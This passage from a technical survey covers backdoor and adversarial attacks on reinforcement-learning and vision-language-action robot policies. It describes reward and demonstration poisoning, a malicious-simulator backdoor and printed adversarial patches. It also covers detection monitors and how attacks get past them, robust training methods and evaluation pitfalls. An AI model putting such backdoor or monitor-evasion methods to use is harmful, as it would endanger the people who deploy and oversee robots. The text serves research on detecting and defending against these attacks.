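where $a^+$ is the target action and the first term is 1 if the agent took it and 0 otherwise. The second term cancels everything the agent will earn afterwards. In the example, the alternative is now worth −99 + 99 = 0 and the target action is still worth 1. The adversary also adjusts the reward on the step before, so that the triggered step doesn't distort the value of clean states. With both changes, the best policy in the poisoned task always obeys the trigger and is also the best policy in the clean task.

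The adversary waits until an episode ends, estimates $V(s_{t+1})$ by adding up the rewards the agent received, and edits the record before the learner uses it. This requires access to the machine that runs the training.

The SleeperNets attack had a success rate of 100 per cent in all six test environments, which included driving, robot navigation and bitcoin trading. The adversary could poison at most 0.005 to 0.5 per cent of observations, depending on the environment. It poisoned only while the success rate was below 100 per cent, so it could use less than the limit, and in Breakout it poisoned just 0.001 per cent. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned policies earned at least 96.5 per cent of the normal return. These are the best results from several settings. One environment, the driving task Highway Merge, needed large false rewards. The target action there often causes a crash,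 and with the smallest rewards tried, the success rate was about 30 per cent.

### Backdoors with believable rewards

A one-line check would catch large false rewards. Q\*bert's normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, while SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from −5 to 6 when their size was not limited. Many training programs would remove such values anyway because they clip rewards to a fixed range.

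Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, kept the false rewards within the range the adversary had already seen and compensated by falsifying the recorded actions. Their attack, Q-Incept, finds steps on which the agent's action worked out well, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The learner then credits the target action with a good outcome that a different action produced.

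The table compares attack success rates when all three attacks have to keep their rewards within the normal range.

| Environment | Share of steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87% | 54% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 56% | 23% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11% | 14% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
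| Network defence | 1% | 93% | 0% | 6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 62% | 2% | 1% |

With rewards clipped, SleeperNets' success rate in Highway Merge fell from 100 per cent to 2 per cent, even though the limit on the share of observations it could poison rose from 0.5 to 10 per cent. Even Q-Incept struggled in this task, where all rewards are positive and the adversary can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Clipping is a simple defence that nearly stops the two older attacks in some tasks, but it isn't reliable in general, since both still succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time in Breakout.

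The newest attack in this series works without tampering with the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who releases a simulator with a built-in backdoor attack. Many robotics simulators only receive actions and return states, and the user's own code computes the rewards. The attack, called Daze, relies on the fact that random actions are bad in almost any task. If the agent sees the trigger and doesn't take the target action, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. If it does take the target action, the simulator carries on as though the trigger had never appeared. The agent therefore does best in training by taking the target action whenever it sees the trigger, and the harm appears only after deployment, when the robot actually carries out that action.

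Daze had success rates of 92 to 99 per cent on three simulated MuJoCo robots with triggers on 1 per cent of steps. The clean return was 6 per cent below normal on one robot and slightly above normal on the other two. The trigger in these tests was an extra number added to the observation, which is easier to learn than a pattern in an image. The success rates in simulation were 92 and 93 per cent on two further tasks that used depth-camera images.

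Rathbun and colleagues then moved these two policies to real robots. When the trigger appeared, a wheeled robot accelerated into another at a crossing, and a robot waiter turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. They presented these as demonstrations and reported no success rate on real hardware. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also reports a working backdoor on a real wheeled robot, using printed triggers. These triggers work because the policy was trained on them, unlike the printed patches that attackers use at test time.

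### A robot that lets go

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually learn from recorded demonstrations, so an adversary can plant a backdoor by falsifying some recordings. In *DropVLA* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues added a visual marker to a few demonstrations and changed the recorded action to "open the gripper", so that the robot would drop whatever it was holding.

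In simulation, poisoning 0.31 per cent of the 432 training demonstrations, or roughly one recording, gave an attack success rate of 98.7 per cent. Without the marker, the policy completed its tasks 99 per cent as often as an unpoisoned one. At the same poisoning rate, triggers in the written instruction had an average success rate of only 31 per cent, and results varied greatly between training runs.

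On a real robot arm, with 4 per cent of demonstrations poisoned, the attack worked in only 20 per cent of 200 trials, probably because the marker's position in the image shifted as the arm and camera moved. In simulation, Xu and colleagues found that moving the marker to the centre of the image cut the success rate from 99.5 to 0.5 per cent, although changing its shape, size or opacity made no difference. An adversary could presumably train with the marker in many positions, so a better attack might succeed more often on a real arm.

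### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A test can expose a backdoor only if it contains the trigger, and adversaries choose triggers that don't occur naturally. In Safety Car, for example, the SleeperNets trigger was a sensor reading of four vases around the car, but the task has only one vase, so clean episodes would never produce the trigger, however many were run.

Tests with small perturbations have the same gap. An adversary with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01, for example, can't draw a visible patch, so a policy could resist every perturbation within that limit and still respond to such a patch. Trying patches at random is impractical unless the tester knows roughly what to look for, because a 6-by-6 square of black or white pixels has about 69 billion possible patterns for each place it could appear.

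A stronger attack might find the trigger, but the result would be hard to interpret because ordinary policies also fail under strong attacks. A harmful input therefore doesn't show that anyone planted a trigger. Tests without the trigger do catch backdoors that reduce normal performance. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted TrojDRL to a simulated running robot, the robot's return without the trigger fell from 1,736 to 604.

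### What detection methods achieve

Some detection methods examine the finished network. Neural Cleanse, which comes from image classification, searches for the smallest patch that makes a network give a particular output. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. Kiourti and colleagues found that it recovered something close to the true trigger from their Breakout policy. It failed when they trained the policy to act randomly in response to the trigger, because the trigger then didn't lead to any one output.

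They also tried activation clustering, which sorts the network's internal activity for one action into two groups, in the hope that one will contain the triggered frames. But a policy may choose the same action, such as moving left, for several ordinary reasons. Even when 10 per cent of the sample contained the trigger, those frames were grouped with ordinary ones. Sorting into three groups would have isolated them, but a defender wouldn't know to use three.

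Other methods try to remove the trigger from each observation before the policy sees it. One keeps only the patterns common in clean observations. Against Q-Incept on Q\*bert, it cut the attack success rate to 18 per cent and preserved most of the return. However, it left a smudge where the trigger had been. Rathbun and colleagues trained a new backdoor to respond to the smudge, and no setting of the defence then stopped the attack without ruining the policy's play.

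A monitor can instead look for unusual behaviour while the policy runs. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) records the policy in a clean environment and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to the recordings. The uncertainty is high for observations and actions unlike the recorded ones, so the monitor flags those steps. It needs neither the network's weights nor the rest of the episode. SHINE, an earlier method, has to wait for the episode to finish, by which time a robot may already have crashed.

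PolicyGuard's AUROC averaged about 0.86 across seven games, both for triggers in the image and for triggers made up of an opponent's moves. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Guo and Huang report AUROCs near 0.5 for Neural Cleanse and a related method against backdoors they describe as hard-coded.

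An AUROC of 0.86 is still far too low for a usable alarm. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 77 per cent of triggered steps would also flag about 23 per cent of clean ones. A robot that stopped at every alarm would stop too often to be useful. Rare but harmless situations are especially likely to cause false alarms because, like triggered ones, they are unfamiliar.

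Backdoors are also harder to distinguish from ordinary weaknesses when the trigger consists of an opponent's moves. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for sequences of moves that make the policy perform badly, then steers the policy away from the resulting mistakes without retraining it. A search like this might also find the cyclic attack on KataGo, which exploits a weakness that nobody planted. Whether a weakness was planted may not matter to someone who only wants the policy to stop failing.

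Newer defences aim to avoid retraining. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying on resource-intensive retraining and abnormal rewards. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its run-time defence for VLA models reduces the success of two backdoor attacks and preserves performance on clean inputs. One of the two backdoors survives further training on clean data, so an owner can't count on retraining to remove it.

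Most of these defences need some clean data for comparison, which a malicious simulator doesn't provide. A monitor fitted to recordings from Daze's simulator would learn to treat the triggered behaviour as normal. The random steps are also hard to spot, because developers often add random disturbances to a simulator to prepare a policy for the real world. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they acknowledge that inspection may miss the attack.

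## Training policies to resist attacks and testing the result

A developer can train a policy to resist attacks after deployment. One method is to let an attacker alter the policy's observations during training. Another is to train the policy on true observations and add a penalty for behaviour that an attacker could exploit. The defence then needs testing, and many published tests have been too weak to show whether a defence works.

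### Training against a learned attacker

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, which introduced the SA-RL attack, also turned it into a defence called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). The procedure repeats two steps:

1. It freezes the victim and trains the attacker on a batch of play.
2. It freezes the attacker and trains the victim on episodes in which the attacker alters the observations.

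A later version, PA-ATLA, does the same with PA-AD as the attacker.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, give an example of what a policy can learn from training against an attacker. An agent has to cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. It should take the narrow bridge when it can see clearly, but the wide one is safer in fog. An agent that only reacts smoothly to what it sees might still choose the narrow bridge. An agent trained against an attacker falls off the narrow bridge and learns to avoid it.

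The attacker must also be trained, which roughly doubles the number of environment steps. On three of their four tasks, Nakanishi and colleagues trained ordinary PPO for 5 million steps and ATLA for 10 million. Their own method, VALT, avoids the extra steps by deriving the attacker from the victim's value estimates with the sign reversed.

### Adding a robustness penalty to the loss

The alternative is to keep training on true observations and change what the training minimises:

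$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual loss, such as PPO's, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much nominal return the developer will give up for robustness. Three well-known methods differ in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}$.

SA-Reg (the state-adversarial regulariser) comes from the 2020 paper that defined the SA-MDP. It penalises the largest change in behaviour that any permitted observation $\hat s$ could cause:

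$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)\right]$$

$D$ measures how different two sets of action probabilities are, and in practice it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the policy samples a robot joint's movement from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s))^2 / 2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the worst permitted observation moves the mean from 0.3 to 0.5, the penalty is $0.04/0.5 = 0.08$.

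The justification for SA-Reg is the bound described earlier, which limits the loss of value to a constant times the change in action probabilities. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects that constant to $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the earlier example this gives 20,000 instead of 19,802, so the bound is about as loose as before. SA-Reg also treats harmless and fatal changes in behaviour alike, and it would not penalize a policy that always took the same action.

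RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes into account whether an action is good. It uses the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is positive for actions that are better than the policy's average. It then computes PPO's loss for a pessimistic version of the policy:

$$\pi^{\text{wc}}(a|s) = \begin{cases} \text{lowest probability of } a \text{ over } B(s) & \text{if } A(s,a) \ge 0 \\ \text{highest probability of } a \text{ over } B(s) & \text{if } A(s,a) < 0 \end{cases}$$

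$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RADIAL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,A(s,a)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data (the formula leaves out PPO's clipping). Suppose that permitted observations can move the probability of a good action anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, and that of a bad action between 0.05 and 0.3. RADIAL uses 0.4 and 0.3, so training raises the minimum for the good action and lowers the maximum for the bad one. The advantage still assumes that nobody interferes after the current step.

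WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which Liang, Sun and colleagues published in 2022, drops this assumption. It trains a second Q-network on worst-case values:

$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \min_{\hat a \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s',\hat a)\right]$$

$A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that some permitted observation could make the agent take in the next state, $s'$. Suppose that crossing a short, narrow bridge gives a reward of 10, crossing a long, wide one gives 8, and falling gives −50. If a false observation can make the agent step off the narrow bridge but not the wide one, their worst-case values are −50 and 8. The policy learns to favour actions with high worst-case values as well as high ordinary ones, so it can learn to take the wide bridge without training against an attacker. The published method also includes a version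 of SA-Reg that gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

### Bounding a network's output

All three penalties depend on a network's possible outputs over all of $B(s)$, which contains too many observations to try one by one. Researchers therefore compute a range guaranteed to contain every possible output.

A single neuron shows how. Suppose it receives two sensor readings and outputs $\max(0, z)$, where

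$$z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.1$$

With readings of 0.4 and 0.2, $z$ is 0.3. If an adversary may change each reading by up to 0.1, it can increase $z$ to at most $0.3 + 0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.8$ by raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$. The opposite changes give the lowest value, $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$. The neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 0.8.

Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer, using each layer's ranges as the next layer's inputs. It is fast, but it treats the ranges as independent. If two neurons both pass on $x_1$ unchanged and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But the method uses only the range of each neuron's output, 0.3 to 0.5, so it computes a range from −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. Such errors build up in a deep network.

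A more precise method, CROWN, tracks how each neuron depends on the original inputs, so the two copies of $x_1$ would cancel. It can do this because it bounds $\max(0,z)$ above and below with straight lines. For the neuron in the example, the upper line is $0.8z + 0.16$. At $z = 0.3$ this gives 0.4, but the true output is 0.3, so the bound is still not exact.

A developer can also search for the worst observation with gradient steps instead of computing a guaranteed range, but this tends to underestimate the danger. The search starts at the true observation, where the change in behaviour and its gradient are both zero, so it needs a random push to move. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that SA-Reg's original code implemented this push incorrectly, so early in training the search could barely leave its starting point.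 The bug made the underestimate worse, and later projects that built on the code inherited it. The same paper found that some other published results came from code that didn't match the described method: RADIAL's code used a different loss from the published one, and WocaR-RL's code left out the weighting of states.

### Certificates for a single action

A developer can also use guaranteed ranges after training to produce a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change an output or lower a return beyond a stated bound. For example, if the chosen action's lowest possible Q-value is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action, no perturbation within the budget can change the choice.

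*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) summarises the main methods. While the policy runs, CARRL uses the range of possible values for each action to pick the one with the highest guaranteed value. If one action's value could be from 0.2 to 0.9 and another's from 0.5 to 0.6, CARRL takes the second, even if the first looks better on the observation it received.

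CROP works without examining the network's layers. It averages the Q-values over many copies of the observation with random noise added, and this averaging limits how quickly they can change. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest averaged Q-values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then no perturbation with an $L_2$ size below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

can change the action. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and values of 0.8 and 0.6, the guaranteed size is $0.05 \times (0.842 - 0.253) = 0.029$. For the Pong observation, with its 28,224 numbers, this covers a change of only 0.00018 to every pixel, or about a twentieth of one grey level.

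This kind of certificate guarantees only that the action will stay the same. It would be equally valid for a policy that reliably chooses a bad action, such as steering into a wall.

### Certificates for a whole episode

If the environment has no randomness and every action in an episode has a certificate, the attacker can't change the return. But if even one action lacks a certificate, the attacker may be able to send the agent down a new route, which the developer also has to follow. CROP includes a search that follows these routes. With 20 uncertified steps and two possible actions at each, there can be more than a million of them.

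Policy smoothing, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids this search by adding random noise to every observation while the policy runs. An attack then only moves the centre of the noise. If this shift is much smaller than the width of the noise, the agent receives nearly the same range of observations as before, so its average return can't fall far. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound can be calculated as if the attacker used its whole budget on the first observation, which reduces the problem to comparing two overlapping bell curves.

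For returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a formula that Li and colleagues derive for the overlap implies that the average return can fall by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget for the whole episode. The table applies this to a policy with an average return of 0.9, using the noise level from their Lunar Lander experiment, $\sigma = 0.05$.

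| Total budget | Largest possible fall | Guaranteed average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0 |

More noise strengthens the guarantee. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a budget of 0.1 could lower the average by at most 0.20. But the policy would have to work with much noisier observations even when nobody is attacking it.

Long episodes weaken the guarantee because the budget has to cover every step. An attacker who spreads a total $L_2$ budget of 0.1 evenly over 1,000 steps can change each observation by only 0.003. The learned attacks described earlier have a separate budget for each step and use far more in total. Shifting all 17 of HalfCheetah's readings by 0.15 for 1,000 steps gives a total of $0.15 \times \sqrt{17{,}000} \approx 19.6$, nearly 200 times as much. A policy could therefore have a valid certificate of this kind and still fail under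 SA-RL.

Li and colleagues certify a measure that reflects both the average return and how much returns vary. They found that training a policy to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed value, until the policy became too cautious to achieve high returns. They assume that the attack affects only the first observation. Their guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence because they estimate returns from sampled episodes.

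Another approach tracks all the possible states from step to step. The range of possible actions gives a range of possible next states, which gives a wider range of actions, and so on. If the range grew by 5 per cent per step, it would be 131 times as wide after 100 steps. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues reduce this growth by passing whole sets of perturbed observations through the network during training and penalising the size of the resulting set of actions. This made formal verification possible for perturbations up to nine times as large as with standard reinforcement learning.

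### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A certificate gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, while an attack gives an upper bound. Most defended policies have no useful certificate, so the evidence that they are robust is a high return under attack. A high return could mean that the policy is robust or that the attack was weak.

Masked gradients are a common reason that attacks perform poorly. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on networks that read voting ballots, explains that a model can look robust because the attack estimates its gradient incorrectly. Some of the networks made predictions with such high confidence that rounding errors reduced their gradients to zero. Modifying the attack's loss function solved this problem. A DQN policy appears robust in the same way until the attacker adds a softmax.

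Reinforcement learning may itself mask gradients. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained some image classifiers in the usual way and others with a policy-gradient method that rewarded correct guesses. The table shows each classifier's accuracy under four attacks on a set of small photographs.

| Attack | Usual training | Reinforcement learning |
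|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 5% | 56% |
| A stronger gradient attack, from the AutoAttack suite | 15% | 17% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 12% | 12% |
| Images crafted against the usual classifier | 6% | 8% |

PGD repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. On the classifier trained by reinforcement learning, the gradients were small and tended to reverse direction from one step to the next, so PGD made little progress. The other attacks still found harmful images. Zou and colleagues tested classifiers, which make a single decision, so their result may not carry over to control policies. But PPO is also a policy-gradient method, so a PPO policy that has been shown to withstand only PGD may not be robust.

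The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs or retrains for the particular defence. SA-RL is a good starting point because it doesn't need the victim's gradients. But its training can fail, for example because of a poor learning rate, and this can make the victim look robust.

In their paper on importance sampling, Andam and colleagues trained policies with six defences and attacked each policy with PA-AD at 432 settings. The strongest 5 per cent of settings against each defence overlapped little from one defence to another. A researcher who tunes an attack on an old defence and reuses the settings on a new one is therefore likely to overestimate how robust the new one is.

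The average return across attackers can be misleading too. In the same paper, the policy with the best average of the five collapsed under some attackers, while another with a lower average never collapsed. Andam and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the lowest return, or the average against the most damaging few per cent of attackers.

### 2,328 attackers per policy

In *A Unified and Constrained View*, Andam and colleagues applied this approach on a large scale. They tested eight training methods on three MuJoCo robots and attacked each reported policy with 2,328 attackers (1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust SARSA). Earlier studies they cite used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. The search grids in their other paper imply that the 2,328 attackers came from 776 different settings, each tried with three random seeds.

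One full sweep, for one method on one robot, took about 1,382 CPU-hours, two-thirds of it for PA-AD. Together, the 24 sweeps took about 33,000 CPU-hours, not counting training the policies or the tests used to select them. The $L_\infty$ budgets were the usual 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

The table gives each policy's nominal return, followed by its return under the most harmful attacker. Each figure summarises 1,000 episodes.

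| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
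| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

On Walker2d, every penalty failed when used alone. Under attack, SA-Reg's return fell from 6,129 to 401 and WocaR-RL's from 6,403 to 185, but a policy trained with both penalties still earned 4,444. Combining penalties also worked well on HalfCheetah, where WocaR-RL alone had fallen from 5,666 to −89. It helped much less on Hopper, where RADIAL with SA-Reg did slightly worse than SA-Reg alone and all eight policies lost at least 43 per cent of their return.

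Andam and colleagues left SA-Reg out of WocaR-RL and the other methods to isolate what each contributes, but the published WocaR-RL includes a weighted form of it. WocaR-RL's fall to −89 therefore shows that worst-case values aren't enough on their own, but it doesn't show that the complete method fails. When Nakanishi and colleagues tested WocaR-RL with its smoothness penalty, its lowest returns were 1,566 on HalfCheetah and 3,791 on Walker2d.

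Andam and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for combining penalties. They prove that the gap between the nominal and worst-case returns is at most

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{RADIAL}}}{1-\gamma} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{TV}}\right]$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted observation can cause, which is what SA-Reg reduces. They prove a similar bound for WocaR-RL. Making only one of the two terms small doesn't make the bound small, so it makes sense to penalise both. But this bound is also very loose, so it can't predict how much a combination will help, or explain why it helps more on Walker2d than on Hopper.

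The three methods labelled RaC (robustness as a constraint) adjust $\lambda$ automatically. For RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, the developer sets a limit on how much of its return the policy may lose under attack, and training raises $\lambda$ whenever a bound on the loss exceeds that limit. One of these two methods had the highest return under attack on every robot. A policy can still lose more than the limit, because the practical version leaves out part of the bound and estimates the rest from recent play. The RaC-SA policy for Hopper lost 53 per cent of its return under attack, despite a limit of 20 per cent.

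### How far the sweep can be trusted

The study covers three simulated robots with 11 or 17 sensor readings each, and policies with two layers of 64 neurons. It provides little evidence about policies that work from camera images, where both the attacks and the bounds behave differently.

Andam and colleagues trained each method with many settings, discarded policies with low nominal returns, and tested the rest against 40 Robust SARSA attackers. They ran the full sweep on the policies that did well and reported the one with the best return under attack. Each successful result is therefore the best of several attempts at the same test, and a new policy trained in the same way would probably do somewhat worse. The same selection makes the failures more convincing, because the SA-Reg policy that fell to 401 was the best that SA-Reg produced on Walker2d.

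Their summary statistic, the interquartile mean, also favours the policies because it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the episodes. A robot that fell over in a fifth of its episodes could score the same as one that never fell. This could matter for RaC-Radial, whose return on Walker2d under Robust SARSA was 4,849 with a standard deviation of 2,002.

A defended policy's return also depends on the attack budget. The other paper introduces a defence called Advis, which estimates the return under attack by reweighting episodes the policy has already played. Under the Robust SARSA attack on Walker2d, Advis's return fell from 3,190 at the usual budget of 0.05 to 910 at twice that budget, while SA-Reg's fell from 803 to 107.

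That paper also ran the full sweep on ATLA and PA-ATLA. ATLA's lowest returns were 343 on HalfCheetah, 869 on Hopper and 222 on Walker2d. Nakanishi and colleagues measured 3,504, 1,806 and 2,359 for ATLA with the same budgets. They trained it for 10 million steps, compared with 2 million in Andam and colleagues' study, added a smoothness penalty on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and used far fewer attackers. The low scores may therefore come from short training, stronger attacks, or both.

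### Other test suites from 2025 and 2026

Andam and colleagues tried many settings but only three kinds of attack, and they trained both SA-RL and PA-AD with PPO. Nakanishi and colleagues ran eight attacks on each policy, with fewer settings and only 20 episodes per test. They trained SA-RL and PA-AD once with PPO and once with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that learns from stored experience as well as new play.

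On Walker2d, their PPO policy with SA-Reg had a nominal return of 4,323. Its return was 4,101 against SA-RL trained with PPO, but only 293 against SA-RL trained with SAC. On Hopper, the PPO attacker was stronger, with a return of 1,528 against it and 3,686 against the SAC attacker. Testing with either algorithm alone would have made one of these policies look robust. SA-Reg's failure on Walker2d therefore appears in two separate studies with different attackers. Even so, a wide sweep with one algorithm might miss a weakness that another would find.

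The suite should also include simple attacks. VALT's best version on HalfCheetah kept a return of at least 5,216 against all four learned attackers, but a PGD attack on its Q-values reduced its return to 4,647. On the four-legged Ant, PGD reduced the same version's return to 1,487.

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a software library meant to standardise such tests. They tested six agents under four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence conditions, for 192 combinations and 115,200 episodes. The simulated tasks were landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. The defences clean up each observation before the policy receives it, for instance by averaging the last three, and leave the policy itself unchanged.

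Each combination's score is its return averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without attack or defence, so 1 means no loss. Averaging recent observations was the most reliable defence in the landing task, where it raised one agent's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75. Some defences did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones reduced another agent's score from 0.79 to −2.02. In the driving task, it reduced an agent's score from 1.00 to 0.15, although the attacks had hardly affected that agent.

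These results are weak evidence for the defences that did well. The library includes only gradient attacks computed separately for each time step, and no learned attackers. Its attacks also aren't adaptive, because they have access to the policy but not to the defence. An attacker that knew about the averaging could shift the average by pushing several observations in a row in the same direction, as in Liang and colleagues' temporally coupled attacks.

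The benchmark also shows how a poor policy can appear robust. The PPO agent in the landing task scored as high as 1.47 under attack. Mohan and colleagues explain that the agent was barely better than random, so small disturbances sometimes improved its play. In the driving task, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 against every attack and with every defence, including those that crippled another agent. The simplest explanation is that it drove the same way whatever it observed.

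## Printed patches and altered objects that mislead robots

Attackers who can't get into a robot's software can still put something in front of its camera, such as a printed sheet of coloured shapes (an adversarial patch) or an object with a specially designed surface. They don't have to overwrite the image stream, but anyone in the room can see the patch or object, so the tiny perturbation budgets of the earlier attacks no longer apply.

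### What a printed patch has to withstand

A printed perturbation, unlike a digital one, doesn't reach the network exactly as the attacker computed it. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) describe the main obstacles in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A printer can't reproduce every colour, a camera adds noise and shifts the colours again, and nobody can mount a patch at exactly the planned position and angle. The lighting may also change, and the patch looks larger as the camera approaches. If the camera is on the robot's wrist, the view changes with every movement.

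Attackers therefore optimise the patch over many simulated viewing conditions at once. The method is called expectation over transformation:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\, J\big(\pi(\text{paste}(x,\, t(p)))\big) \Big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, and $P$ contains every patch of the permitted size and colours. The image $x$ comes from a collection of camera views, and $t$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. The program pastes the transformed patch into the image and runs the policy $\pi$ on the result. The loss $J$ measures how harmful the resulting action is, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over images and transformations. In practice, the program draws a few pairs of images and transformations, adjusts the patch to raise their average loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

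Suppose one patch makes a robot fail 95 per cent of the time from straight ahead but only 5 per cent of the time from each of four other angles, an average of 23 per cent. A second patch that causes failure 60 per cent of the time from every angle is weaker from straight ahead, but this method would select it because its average is higher.

The patch may still fail under conditions the attacker left out. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) rotated their patch by up to 30 degrees either way and changed its size by up to 10 per cent. They had no reason to expect it to work at 60 degrees or from twice the distance.

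### A toy robot trained by reinforcement learning

Pan and colleagues ran what they believed was the first physical attack on a robot controlled by a reinforcement-learning policy. The robot was an Anki Vector, a small toy with a camera, in a closed playground. Its DQN policy chose between moving forward, turning left and turning right. The reward was 3 for moving forward and −10 for hitting anything.

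The researchers optimised a patch to trigger the action that the policy ranked lowest, printed it and mounted it in five positions. They tested each position from 50 viewing angles between −60 and 60 degrees. With the patch directly in front of the robot, the white-box attack succeeded 55 per cent of the time and the black-box attack 50 per cent. With the patch to the left, the rates fell to 33 and 29 per cent.

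The black-box version estimates the gradient by changing a pixel slightly in each direction and comparing the policy's outputs. Doing this for every pixel of an 84-by-84 image takes 14,112 queries. Pan and colleagues searched mainly around the pixels that turned out to matter. In a driving simulator, this cut the number of queries to about 6,000 and weakened the attack only slightly.

These success rates measure how often the patch triggered the chosen action, not how much reward the robot would lose over an episode. A wrong turn in the middle of an empty playground may do no harm. The results also include no random patch for comparison. The experiment does show that a printed pattern can change a reinforcement-learning policy's decisions on real hardware.

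### From camera images to movements

Most recent physical attacks target VLA models, which take in camera images, a written instruction, and the positions of the robot's joints. The model divides each image into small squares and turns each square and each piece of the instruction into a list of numbers called a token. A large network combines the tokens and outputs a movement, which for one arm is typically seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation, and one to open or close the gripper.

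Many models output movements in groups called action chunks. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the open-source model OpenVLA, produces eight movements per chunk and carries out 20 per second, so it processes new images every 0.4 seconds.

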